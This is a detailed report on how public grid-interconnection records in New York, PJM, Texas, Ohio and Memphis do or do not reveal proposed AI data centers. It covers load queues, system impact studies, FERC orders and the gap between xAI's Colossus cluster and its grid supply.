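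An outsider would need months of research to learn as much about most of the Virginia or Ohio requests. The entry still doesn't identify a tenant, and its stated purpose rests on the project's name, which the developer chose. A developer may call a site an AI data center before any AI company has agreed to use it.

Directories like Infrasure's need checking against the original queue. Infrasure describes project 1731, a data center, as "300 MW generation" and measures its progress against the timetable for power plants, which have a different study process. A reader who relied on that label would leave the project off a list of data centers.

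### Lake Mariner and the Operating Committee

The public can also follow a project through NYISO's meeting records. Lake Mariner is a campus on the shore of Lake Ontario where the company TeraWulf began by mining bitcoin and later added AI computing. One of its expansions, "Lake Mariner Data II," is number 1670 in the queue. NYISO's *Final Motions* (2024) records that the Operating Committee, in which utilities, power companies and customers vote on technical matters, unanimously approved the scope of the expansion's system impact study on June 21, 2024.

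A scope is the plan for a study and sets which tests the engineers will run. The June vote is therefore evidence that the expansion was moving through the process, but not that the grid could serve it. The motion also doesn't list the number of megawatts, which a reader has to look up in the queue by project number.

When the study is finished, a planning subcommittee reviews the report and recommends whether to approve it. The committee then votes again. For example, it approved the scope for Micron's second chip factory at the same June meeting and later approved the completed study, as RTO Insider reported.

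Even an approved study doesn't establish that a project is feasible. In July 2024, the committee approved one for the Champlain Solar power plant although the local utility, NYSEG, had raised concerns that the connection was infeasible. Staff agreed to record the concerns in the minutes (NYISO, 2024) but would not add them to the report, because the subcommittee had already reviewed it. NYISO noted that the study was non-binding. NYSEG abstained and everyone else voted in favor.

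The public can therefore learn a project's name and the dates of both votes, but it usually can't read the study. Before NYISO's first call about a project, participants need clearance to see information about critical energy infrastructure, and some must also sign the utility's confidentiality agreement. Anyone without the required clearance or agreement must leave before the engineers discuss the power system.

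The same secrecy applies to power plants. The public version of Cordelio Power's *System Reliability Impact Study* (2025), filed with New York State, is a title page and a one-paragraph notice that the study contains critical infrastructure information, trade secrets and other confidential material. For loads, the best public guide to what a study contains is NYISO's November 2025 procedure. Lake Mariner's study may differ in some details because its scope predates that procedure.

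### What a system impact study contains

The engineers compare two computer models of the grid, one with the new site and one without it, called the base case. In New York, the base case represents the grid five years ahead and includes only those other new projects that meet NYISO's planning rules, so it may omit a neighboring data center that has only applied. If such a neighbor is likely to make a problem worse, the engineers can run an extra test that includes it at its full requested load.

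NYISO may also model several new projects together if they are moving forward at about the same time and could combine to cause a problem. It then works out how much each one contributes to it.

The customer supplies most of the information about the campus. It submits a diagram of the connection, an electrical model of its equipment, a ramp schedule, and the site's expected daily and seasonal load. It also tells NYISO whether it would reduce demand when the grid is short of power. According to the market monitor, the customers behind most large loads in the queue don't intend to.

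NYISO also asks customers what kind of load they plan to connect. The examples in its procedure include traditional data centers, cryptocurrency mines and "artificial intelligence training or inference data centers." This is more specific than what Dominion and ERCOT list for their applications. But the AI example combines training and inference, so a customer may be able to answer "AI" without saying which. The answer is also the customer's own description of a site that may not open for years.

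NYISO then tests the combined model. *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order* (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026), a NYISO presentation about revising the process, lists steady-state, stability, short-circuit and transfer analyses.

In the steady-state analysis, engineers calculate how much power will flow through each line once the campus is running, and whether that is within the line's limit. They repeat the calculation with one line out of service, and then with two. Suppose a developer wants to connect a 250-megawatt campus to a substation that already serves 100 megawatts. Three lines feed the substation, each can carry 200 megawatts, and the power divides evenly among them.

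| Lines in service | Load on each line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 117 MW | Within the limit |
| Two | 175 MW | Within the limit |
| One | 350 MW | 150 MW over the limit |

The campus passes with one line out but fails with two. A fourth line would solve the problem, because two would remain after two failures. The customer could instead cut its request to 100 megawatts. Real networks are far more complicated, and operators can often adjust the grid between the two failures, but the principle is the same. The engineers also check voltages, which can fall too low when a large load draws power through a weakened network.

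In the stability analysis, engineers simulate the first seconds after a fault, such as a lightning strike on a line, to see whether the grid settles down again and how the new load responds. Data centers can cause trouble because many of them switch to backup power when the voltage dips, which removes hundreds of megawatts of demand from the grid at once. In the short-circuit analysis, engineers check that circuit breakers can interrupt the surge of current during a fault. In the transfer analysis, they calculate whether the new load reduces how much power can safely move from one part of the state to another.

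Only some of this material describes the campus.

| Part of the study | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Requested load and ramp schedule | The campus |
| Type of load, daily profile and flexibility | The campus, according to the customer |
| Electrical model of the site | The campus, mainly its response to faults |
| Base case | The grid five years ahead |
| Overloads and voltage problems | The grid with the campus running |
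| Possible upgrades | The grid |

For the main tests, the engineers in effect treat the campus as a fixed load at its full requested size. They use the ramp schedule only to check whether problems would begin before it reaches that size. They don't need a forecast of the computing work, and the study doesn't include one. In the example above, the overload would be the same if the 250 megawatts belonged to an aluminum smelter, or if the data center switched from training to inference.

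If the campus fails a test, the study identifies upgrades or changes to the project that would solve the problem. These suggestions are not binding, and the study does not estimate their cost, which the local utility works out later. National Grid, for example, calculates the customer's contribution during engineering and design, and requires about 10% of the total project cost before it begins that work.

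That payment is a much stronger sign of commitment than the $150,000 the customer puts down for the impact study. On a $50 million connection, 10% would be $5 million. NYISO's part in the process ends with the impact study, which it estimates takes about nine months, so a project with an approved study is still well short of a contract.

### The federal orders and New York's answer

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or change them. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving the new loads while keeping the grid reliable and affordable. As FERC (2026) restated in an August order, PJM and its utilities had to either explain why their rules were still fair without provisions for large loads or propose such provisions.

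FERC's definition of a large load may matter as much to outsiders as the new study rules. It covers a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, "behind one or more" connection points. A list that followed this definition would show a campus with three 300-megawatt connections as one 900-megawatt load, rather than as three projects, as Dominion's records do. Sites that share a connection with their own power plant fall into a separate category.

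FERC criticized New York's study process because it was not mandatory and, in its view, was too unsophisticated to assess large loads accurately. It advised NYISO to complete load studies within 60 to 90 days of an application. It also advised NYISO to post the total megawatts of proposed large loads, the grid upgrades they need and the estimated costs, but it did not ask for a public list of sites.

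NYISO proposed a public queue anyway. Under the plan that Gilbraith and Stuart presented in July, a new web page, updated monthly, would track every project of 10 megawatts or more. One spreadsheet would give each project's size, type, location, in-service date and status, and NYISO would add maps. A second would list the upgrades, with their costs and progress, for each project that had completed its impact study.

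The costs would be the biggest addition, since the current impact study contains none. The plan would also make the list more current, because a project's study would expire if its developer hadn't signed an interconnection agreement, or reached an equivalent milestone, within a year. Developers would have to ask permission to change the type of load, so a bitcoin mine that wanted to convert to AI would have to tell NYISO.

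Under the same plan, NYISO would collect far more data about a running site than it would publish. Each facility would send its demand every six seconds, or 14,400 readings a day, as well as hourly meter data and forecasts of its own load. Utilities can already read their customers' meters, but this would give the grid operator separate data for every large site in the state. Nothing in the description of the web page suggests that the public would see this data.

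A proposed limit on how quickly sites can change their demand might make those readings less revealing. Under the limit of 20 megawatts a minute, a 300-megawatt campus would need at least 15 minutes to go from idle to full load. Some researchers hope to show that sudden swings are typical of one kind of computing, but sites would have to smooth out many of those swings before they reached the meter.

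NYISO described all this as a concept for discussion. In November, five grid operators filed plans that differed considerably from one another, according to POWER magazine's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026).

### PJM's first plan and its registry

PJM had already tried to create a list of large loads as part of an earlier plan, which would have required utilities to secure enough new generating capacity to cover the peak demand of their new large loads. PJM would have told zones that fell short to cut demand first in an emergency, according to the American Public Power Association.

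To support these rules, PJM proposed a "Large Load Registry" of every existing or new site with a combined peak of 50 megawatts or more. It would have tracked each site's size, location and in-service date. States could have used it to identify the customers whose power might be cut. The registry would have been open to states, utilities and regulators, subject to confidentiality rules, but not to the public.

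FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. It found that the rules for cutting power intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Neither objection concerned the registry of large loads, but the decision removed its most specific use, and it isn't clear whether PJM will still create the registry.

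In a filing, the US Energy Department supported the more ambitious step of continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled." Howland (2026) described the filing in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* the day before FERC's decision. The department wanted to use this record to assign the cost of new power plants to the customers who had caused it. The record would also help anyone judge how often requests become data centers.

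### The joint study that PJM proposed in November

PJM filed a different plan on November 16 for a process it calls "Fast Energization." PJM would study large loads, power plants and transmission upgrades together, and the review would take about a year, half the current time. The filing is 1,067 pages long, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Isabel Miller (2026) in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*.

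In August, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026) described an early version of the process. It begins with about three months of "winnowing," in three to five rounds of two to three weeks. In each round, PJM runs simplified tests and estimates which upgrades a project would need, their cost and how long they would take. The developer then either drops out or puts up money it could lose, covering a growing share of the estimated cost. After the last round, the money at risk equals 100% of the estimate and the developer gets a provisional agreement.

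PJM and the utilities spend the next eight months on the full set of tests, including the stability and short-circuit analyses that they can't simplify. The last month is for the final agreement.

If PJM published the results of each round, the list of remaining projects would be much better evidence of real plans than a list of applications. A developer with five possible sites can inquire about all five, but it would hesitate to risk the full upgrade cost at every one. Outsiders could also learn within weeks which projects had dropped out, whereas in Virginia a withdrawal can take years to appear.

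The proposal wouldn't replace the local records. Bielak stressed that PJM was not changing how utilities connect large loads. PJM would study the transmission service, which delivers power across the regional network to the site, and the utility would still design the substation. So Dominion and AEP should still have to present most of these connections at public meetings.

#### What the public would see

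PJM's summary of its proposal, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), describes transparency mainly about costs. It says states would get "transparent access" to the cost of transmission improvements driven by data centers, so that they could bill those customers. It doesn't mention a public list of loads or explain which details would stay confidential.

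| Record | What it contains about each site | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| NYISO's current queue | Name, developer, county, megawatts, connection point, dates | Anyone |
| NYISO's proposed web page | Size, type, location, in-service date, status, cost of upgrades | Anyone |
| PJM's proposed registry | Size, location, in-service date | States, utilities and regulators |
| PJM's joint study | Cost of transmission upgrades; other details not specified in PJM's summary | States and utilities, for costs |

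PJM's existing practices don't settle whether it would publish individual load requests. It already publishes the size, location and status of proposed power plants, and Bielak's plan would bring loads into the same request process, so PJM could add them to the same public list. But it publishes only zonal totals from its forecast file, and it designed the registry for officials. FERC's orders include cost transparency as an area of reform, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, but PJM could provide that without identifying any customer.

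The proposal will probably lead to a list that gives megawatts and a rough location but few customers' names. Even if PJM named every applicant, many might be utilities, because PJM isn't changing its definition of who may apply for transmission service. The applicant is often the company that supplies the site with power, as it was for Guss in Virginia.

#### Supporters and critics

PJM argues that separate studies duplicate work and make it hard for states to see how much data centers are adding to transmission costs. It also expects the stricter financial requirements to weed out speculative projects. Natural gas companies could also benefit from the plan, since most of the new power plants proposed in the region would burn gas. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) calls a faster queue good news for drillers, pipelines and landowners.

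In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026), director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that the plan would slow down both power plants and new customers. He calls it a "mega queue" that would "inject chaos." The association's members are the kind of companies that would have to wait in the queue, so they have a stake in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. A large load that now depends on its utility's timetable would also depend on a regional study with hundreds of other projects. FERC advised New York to finish load studies in 60 to 90 days, while PJM wants a year.

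PJM (2025) itself made a similar argument in its November 2025 comments on a federal proposal. It warned that a centralized process for large loads would bring costs, delays and other complications, which were likely to frustrate the goal of connecting customers faster, especially if they disrupted the queue for power plants. It also insisted that utilities remain part of the studies. The new plan keeps the utilities involved. PJM now expects automation and early screening to save enough time to offset the extra work, but nobody has tested that on a combined queue of this size.

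PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments and to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Marcellus Drilling News reports that the process would start in late 2027 and that the first group of projects would not finish it until 2029. Any resulting public list would come too late for projects like the first phase of the campus near Piketon, which OpenAI expects to use in 2028.

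## Duplicate and speculative requests in Texas and central Ohio

A public queue like New York's shows who has applied for power, but many applicants never build anything. Texas is the extreme case. Requests to ERCOT, its grid operator, rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told state senators the total was about 474 gigawatts in June 2026, more than six times the size of Georgia Power's pipeline or Dominion's queue. His breakdown of the projects for July 28 adds up to about 498 gigawatts, so the queue was probably still growing, although the two counts may not cover the same projects.

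The requests have also become larger. ERCOT received 225 in 2025 (Hobbs, *System Planning and Weatherization Update*, 2025). By March 2026, it had another 137 that it hadn't yet processed, totaling about 140 gigawatts by 2036 (ERCOT, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026). Those 137 average just over 1,000 megawatts each, about four times the average request to Dominion.

### From the queue to the meter

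ERCOT sorts the megawatts in its queue into five stages.

| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | ERCOT tracks the project but lacks the information to begin a review |
| Under ERCOT review | ERCOT is checking the project's studies |
| Planning studies approved | ERCOT has accepted the required studies |
| Approved to energize but not operational | The site may take power, but ERCOT hasn't seen it operating |
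| Observed energized | The site is taking power |

A single campus can be in two stages at once. If a developer asks for 1,000 megawatts and ERCOT approves 600, the other 400 go back to "no studies submitted" until someone finds a way to connect them or the developer cancels.

Very little of the queue has reached the last two stages. By its March 2026 update, ERCOT had approved 9,042 megawatts to take power and had observed a monthly peak of 3,883 megawatts. The slides label the reading March 2025, probably by mistake, since ERCOT presented them in March 2026. The approved load was about 2% of the 474 gigawatts in the queue three months later, and the observed load was less than 1%.

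The 3,883 megawatts is the sum of each site's highest draw during the month, even though the sites peaked at different times. Suppose one site peaks at 300 megawatts on Tuesday while its neighbor draws 150, and the neighbor peaks at 200 on Saturday while the first draws 280. Their separate peaks add up to 500 megawatts, but they never draw more than 480 together. ERCOT also reports the sites' combined draw at a single moment, which was 3,801 megawatts. That is only 2% lower, so nearly all the sites must have been running close to their peaks at the same time.

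ERCOT introduces a bigger distortion by adding up each site's highest draw ever for the "observed energized" stage. A bitcoin mine that once used 200 megawatts and now uses 50 still counts as 200. The 5,302 megawatts that ERCOT reported for November 2025 seem to be such a total, which would explain why they exceed the monthly peak in the March update.

These small percentages don't prove that the rest of the queue is fictitious, because most of it isn't due to start yet. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when the queue had just passed 200 gigawatts, most projects had target start dates no later than the second quarter of 2028, and some had dates as late as the end of 2031.

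The projects closest to starting are a better guide to what Texas will get soon. ERCOT (2026) told the state's utility commission in August that 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines had finished every step except the final approval to take power, which they expected by the end of the year. ERCOT expected another six large loads in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 17 in the second. Together these 40 projects would eventually peak at about 15.4 gigawatts, or 3% of the June queue. The first 17 are planned to grow over about five years.

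The queue also leaves out sites below 75 megawatts. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts that had not yet started, totaling about 8.8 gigawatts. That is more than twice the large load it observed running in March.

### Why requests multiply

Requesting power used to cost developers very little. They could join ERCOT's queue by filling in a form, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Applying late can delay a data center, because connecting it to the grid often takes longer than building it. Developers who are unsure about a project therefore have good reason to apply before deciding whether to build.

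Developers may also apply at several sites and build on only one, because they don't know which utility will offer the earliest connection date or which county will approve the buildings. A landowner or developer may apply before it has a tenant, because land is much easier to lease with a power connection. SB Energy may have done this in southern Ohio.

Duplicate requests multiply when the tenant is shopping around too. Suppose an AI company wants 500 megawatts and talks to three developers, each of which applies for 500 megawatts at two sites. The utilities now have requests for 3,000 megawatts, and at most one-sixth of that will be built for this tenant. None of the developers has lied, and they may not know about each other. The utilities' totals would be the same if six AI companies each wanted 500 megawatts.

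Nobody has measured how much of the Texas queue consists of such duplicates. Experts told Utility Dive that a substantial part may be speculative or duplicative (*ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). That is very likely, since the requests total more than five times the grid's record demand, but knowing this doesn't help identify the real projects.

### What the 2025 law changed

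Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 partly to discourage speculative requests. The law sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for the initial study of a large load. For a 1,000-megawatt request, the minimum fee is $100 per megawatt, so it should deter a landowner without firm plans much more than a developer with investors.

The law also requires applicants to disclose similar requests that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the one they are making. Under the rules that followed, they must also report on permits, site work, backup generators and power purchases. Disclosing similar requests could help ERCOT remove some duplicates from its totals, but the disclosures are hard to check. ERCOT lists documents it could request as proof for most of its other requirements, such as purchase orders and construction contracts, but it lists none for the disclosures.

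Requests would still overstate demand even if every developer disclosed its own duplicates. In the example above, disclosing that each developer's two sites are for the same project would reduce the apparent demand from 3,000 megawatts to 1,500. Of that, 1,000 megawatts would still be excess, because three developers are competing for one tenant.

### Batch Zero

In June 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a larger change, under which ERCOT will study requests in groups rather than individually. It will start with a one-time transitional group called Batch Zero. Batch Zero sorts requests into three categories, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

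A project that has already passed certain studies enters as base load, and ERCOT in effect preserves the capacity it was granted. Other eligible projects enter as studied load, with no guaranteed amount. ERCOT will calculate how many megawatts the grid can supply to each of these projects in each year from 2028 to 2032. Projects that qualify for neither category must wait for a later study.

Studied load also requires the developer to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Vegas. For a 1,000-megawatt campus, that comes to $50 million, or 500 times the minimum study fee.

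Vegas gave the senators a preliminary count as of July 28. The averages in the last column follow from his totals.

| Preliminary category | Projects | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, but base or studied not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
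| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

ERCOT therefore expected to exclude about 294 gigawatts, or 59% of the total. Those requests shouldn't all be called speculative, because a developer who applied in the spring might have land, money and a tenant but no finished study. An eligible request doesn't guarantee a data center, and the 65 gigawatts of base load alone equal about three-quarters of the Texas grid's record demand.

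Projects eligible as base load are on average less than half the size of those eligible as studied load. This fits the recent growth in request sizes, since base-load projects tend to be further along. It also means that the largest proposed campuses, which would be the most relevant to AI training, are disproportionately among the projects with no guaranteed capacity.

Each developer had to submit a computer model showing how its site would respond to disturbances on the grid. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. Some of the failures may reflect careless applicants, but ERCOT noted that developers had submitted their data in very different ways, so a poor model is weak evidence that a project isn't serious. ERCOT also received 41 requests for exceptions to the rules. In 21 of them, the developer wanted to join without a qualifying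 study, and ERCOT doesn't plan to pursue any of those.

### The governor's audit

Texas hasn't published a final version of these results, because Governor Greg Abbott called on August 3 for a moratorium on connecting new data centers until the state had audited them. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines to draw power, which left the 17 nearly finished projects waiting.

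On September 3, ERCOT told each utility how it had provisionally classified that utility's projects. The public notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (ERCOT, 2026), doesn't list the projects or give totals. ERCOT then set out to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It plans to file its findings on December 10, a week before the commission meets. Its general counsel has already said that the Batch Zero study won't be ready by the original deadline of April 9, 2027.

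The audit should give ERCOT much better evidence than an application does. ERCOT may ask for deeds, leases, equipment purchase orders, delivery schedules and signed construction contracts, and it can inspect sites whose developers want power before April 2027. It will disqualify projects that fail the audit or don't respond.

ERCOT may also learn who will use some of the sites, information that PJM doesn't request on its form. Some ways of qualifying as base load require a developer to confirm that it has an end-use customer, and ERCOT can request the binding contract. The customer in that contract may not be the final user, and ERCOT probably won't publish the names. It plans a separate report on the projects' effects on communities, but it will name even the projects that ignored its questions only in a confidential version.

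### ERCOT's discount

In its 2025 long-term forecast, ERCOT counted new data centers at about half of the load that utilities had reported, because existing sites had drawn only about half of what they had requested. It also moved start dates back by about six months. ERCOT's assumption about use is lower than PJM's usual 70%, though PJM makes further cuts to non-firm projects. In the March readings, large loads were drawing 43% of the capacity ERCOT had approved, which is roughly consistent with its discount, but some of them were still growing or hadn't started.

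A 50% discount can't correct for a queue that doubles in seven months. ABC13 Houston reported that recent forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, and that ERCOT itself said the forecasts were wrong because of the influx of data centers. ERCOT now wants to delay its next long-term forecast until it has decided which projects count as base load. That should make the statewide forecast more accurate, but an average discount is no better a guide to a single campus in Texas than in PJM's region.

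### Looking for OpenAI's campus in Abilene

OpenAI's campus in Abilene is a good test of whether ERCOT's public reports can be used to identify individual AI sites. Outsiders already know a great deal about the campus, so it should be one of the easiest to find. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports plans to supply it with up to 1,200 megawatts from the grid, on-site gas generators and batteries.

They can't. Under a rule in ERCOT's *Board Report* (2025), information about a large load belongs to the customer and is confidential, so ERCOT may publish only totals. The rule lists what the monthly report should cover:

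- the load zone, which is one of a few large areas of the state
- the utility that owns the transmission lines
- the type of load, such as a data center or a refinery
- the quarter in which the utility submitted the project
- the quarter in which the customer wants power
- the size range
- the stage in ERCOT's process
- whether the site shares a location with a power plant

That would be enough to identify many projects if ERCOT published one row per project, as Georgia Power does, but it mostly publishes a separate chart for each item. A reader can see how much load is in West Texas and how many projects are in each size range, but not how many very large data centers are in West Texas. ERCOT also merges small groups, normally those with fewer than five customers, so that nobody can work out an individual customer's load.

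Abilene would be hard to identify even in a more detailed table. The campus gets part of its power from its own generators, so its grid request could be well below 1,200 megawatts and fall into a lower size range than expected. The higher range wouldn't narrow the search much either, because Henry counted 80 data center and cryptocurrency projects above 1,000 megawatts. ERCOT's definition of a large load does help in one way, because like FERC's, it treats a whole site as one load, however many connections it has.

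Technology companies helped shape the rule. Google proposed changes to the list of items and the wording on customer confidentiality. Lancium, which owns the land under the Abilene campus, then suggested reporting more items than Google had proposed. The final rule calls for "as much specificity as possible" within the limits of confidentiality, so ERCOT has some room to publish more than it does.

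For now, the public knows Abilene's location, tenant and approximate size from companies, journalists and satellite images. A utility's filing for a new line or substation can add engineering details about a Texas site, as similar filings do in Virginia and Ohio. But ERCOT's reports contain no project names or numbers, so an outsider couldn't use them to match such a filing to an entry in the queue. The Texas Tribune faced the same problem statewide and relied on private research companies to count new data centers. Those companies had power estimates for less than half of the centers.

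A company can publish its own place in the queue. Core Scientific, which runs bitcoin mines and AI data centers, described three Texas sites in a filing to the US securities regulator, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

| Site | Capacity | Status in Batch Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Denton | 297 MW and 74 MW | Outside the process |
| Pecos | 300 MW existing, 300 MW more planned | Conditionally included; the planned part is studied load |
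| Hunt | 431 MW planned | Conditionally included, by a route for projects that are already advancing |

This short filing contains more information about individual sites than ERCOT's whole monthly report. It includes the owner, the locations, the megawatts and the status of each request, as well as the fact that construction has begun at Hunt. Core Scientific had a reason to disclose this information because investors care whether it can get power. A private developer with no shareholders to inform could keep it private.

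### AEP Ohio's tariff

Ohio tested data center requests by making developers commit more money to keep them. AEP Ohio had run out of transmission capacity for new data centers in the Columbus area, so it stopped signing contracts there and queued applicants in the order they had first contacted it. In 2025, state regulators approved a data center tariff that requires new customers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A developer with no tenant could therefore owe money for years on an empty site.

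Customers in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a one-time fee. AEP Ohio reportedly had about 30 gigawatts of data center requests before the tariff and 13 gigawatts afterward. The 13-gigawatt figure is the total for the 36 sites in AEP Ohio's November 2025 letter to customers, which doesn't include the 30-gigawatt figure.

The 17-gigawatt drop is good evidence that many of the requests were speculative, but it is only a rough measure of how many. The remaining 13 gigawatts exclude customers who had signed contracts before the tariff took effect, so the two totals may not cover the same group. Some developers may also have moved serious projects to another state or decided to generate their own power. Those who stayed had not committed to much by the September deadline, since they had paid only for a study and the contracts came later.

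Ohio's 57% and the 59% that ERCOT expected to exclude from Batch Zero in Texas measure different things. The Ohio developers withdrew after seeing the price. ERCOT excluded most projects because they lacked a study, including some whose developers might have been willing to pay. In Georgia, a quarter of the pipeline disappeared in three months for reasons that are mostly unknown.

### What the Ohio load study disclosed

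AEP Ohio added all 36 sites to a model of the 2030 grid and ran outage tests much like New York's. It found that it couldn't reliably serve any of them without major new transmission lines, and it divided the sites into three clusters.

| Cluster | Location | New load | Estimated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central Ohio, earlier in the queue | 5,454.5 MW | Late 2031 |
| 2 | Central Ohio, later in the queue | 4,353.2 MW | 2033 |
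| 3 | Elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory | 3,215 MW | Late 2031 |

The letter omits the customers' names, their towns and the size of each site. Each customer privately received its own plan, including the work needed to connect it. Outsiders can learn how much load remained after the tariff and roughly when it could connect, but nothing that would identify a campus.

The dates carry almost no information about the data centers themselves. All customers in a cluster have the same date because it depends on a shared power line. For Clusters 1 and 3, the line would run from Indiana to central Ohio. AEP Ohio assumed that PJM, which hadn't yet chosen a proposal, would pick one from an AEP Ohio sister company. A customer in Cluster 2 could also get a date about two years earlier if a customer ahead of it dropped out, without any change in its own plans.

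The clusters help interpret the requests around New Albany that AEP presented in April 2026. Four of those customers wanted power on June 1, 2030, more than a year before the earliest date in the letter. They may have signed contracts before the tariff, which would exclude them from the 36 sites. Or they may have asked for a date that AEP can't meet. The Piketon request, for December 2027, doesn't fit the letter's timetable either, so AEP probably handled it separately.

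The 36 sites then faced a much stricter test. AEP Ohio planned to send out contracts in late November 2025, and each customer had 60 days to sign or lose its place in the queue. To sign, a customer had to provide collateral and agree to repay AEP Ohio for local grid work if the project was canceled. AEP Ohio assumed that each site would take four years to reach full load, the longest ramp the tariff allows, unless the customer asked for a faster one. A four-year ramp in one of these contracts may therefore be the utility's default rather than the developer's plan.

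AEP Ohio would pass a project's load to PJM only after the customer had signed a contract, which should keep many speculative requests out of PJM's regional plans. But PJM can't invite proposals for the extra transmission that Cluster 2 sites need until AEP Ohio submits their load, so those customers have to sign before anyone has designed the lines that would serve them. AEP Ohio calls 2033 a planning estimate, and it could easily be wrong by years.

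## Memphis: a cluster that trained models before its full grid connection was ready

The request queues in Texas and central Ohio contain many campuses that nobody will build. In Memphis, Tennessee, however, the grid record understated how much computing was in operation. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to make the Grok chatbot, trained models there on a cluster called Colossus while the local grid could supply at most about half the power its chips needed. Its second cluster, Colossus 2, began operating with almost no documented grid supply. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI.

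Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, owns the local wires and buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies seven states. MLGW requires a system impact study for any load of 5 megawatts or more, and TVA's board must approve any load above 100 megawatts.

### The grid record

xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory on Paul Lowry Road, in an industrial park. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on June 5, 2024, as WREG reported. The factory came with a substation next door, so xAI could take some power immediately. It began with 8 megawatts and went up to 50 over the summer, according to Industrial News' *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power*. Both figures are below the level that requires a vote by TVA's board.

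xAI wanted another 100 megawatts, for a total of 150. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from about July 2024, lists what had to happen first. TVA's board had to approve the load, xAI had to agree to cut its demand when the grid was short of power, and someone had to build a new substation and do $1.7 million of work on a 161-kilovolt line.

MLGW's general counsel told TVA's board in an August 1 letter that the utility had finished its system impact study for the 150 megawatts (Sink, 2024). She wrote that federal law made the results confidential, but the fact sheet had already given the main result, that a single line needed an upgrade. Outsiders therefore learned more about this study than they usually can about one in New York.

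TVA's board approved the 150 megawatts on November 7, 2024 (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). The new substation still wasn't supplying power two months later. Fortune (2025) reported on January 7 that xAI was running temporary generators while it waited and that MLGW was reviewing a request for a second 150 megawatts.

The next firm date is May 5, 2025, when MLGW (2025) publicly confirmed that the site was receiving 150 megawatts, 142 from the new substation and 8 from the old one. The full first connection therefore came into service between early January and early May.

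### The computing record

Musk has given two dates for the start of Colossus. On July 22, 2024, he posted that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024). On September 2, he posted that xAI had brought the cluster online that weekend, 122 days after starting. Fortune (2024) quoted the second post and reported that xAI had built the cluster to train Grok 3.

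xAI most likely started in July with only some of the chips and had all of them running by September. Counting back 122 days from the end of August gives a start around May 1, a month before the public announcement. Fortune reported that xAI chose the site only in June, so Musk may have been including some earlier preparation.

Other sources support the basic claim, though Musk has an obvious interest in making the cluster sound early and large. MLGW's fact sheet described the site as already operating. On October 28, NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI was using the 100,000-chip system to train its Grok models. Nvidia sold xAI the chips and has its own reasons to publicize them, but telling investors about a cluster that wasn't running would be risky. Neither Nvidia nor Musk gave start and end dates for any model's training run. By February 18, 2025, the trade magazine R&D World had linked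 the cluster to Grok 3.

### How large the gap was

The shortest defensible estimate of the gap is ten weeks, from Nvidia's announcement to January 7, when the new substation still wasn't supplying power. The longest is nine and a half months, from Musk's July post to MLGW's May update. TVA voted 15 weeks after the July post, so xAI had started training before it had permission to take the power it had requested.

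The gap can also be measured in megawatts. 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts at the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use. xAI's request implies 150 megawatts, and West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* gives the same figure as the site's expected peak. The table uses a range of 100 to 150 megawatts.

| Date | Grid record | Grid power available | Computing record | Power the chips would need |
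|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | 150 MW requested | 8 to 50 MW | Musk announces the start of training on 100,000 chips | 100 to 150 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | MLGW's study finished, TVA's vote pending | Up to 50 MW | Musk announces that all 100,000 chips are online | 100 to 150 MW |
| November 7, 2024 | TVA approves 150 MW | Up to 50 MW | Grok training under way | 100 to 150 MW |
| January 7, 2025 | New substation not yet in service | Up to 50 MW | At least 100,000 chips | At least 100 to 150 MW |
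| May 5, 2025 | 150 MW in service | 150 MW | About 200,000 chips | 200 to 300 MW |

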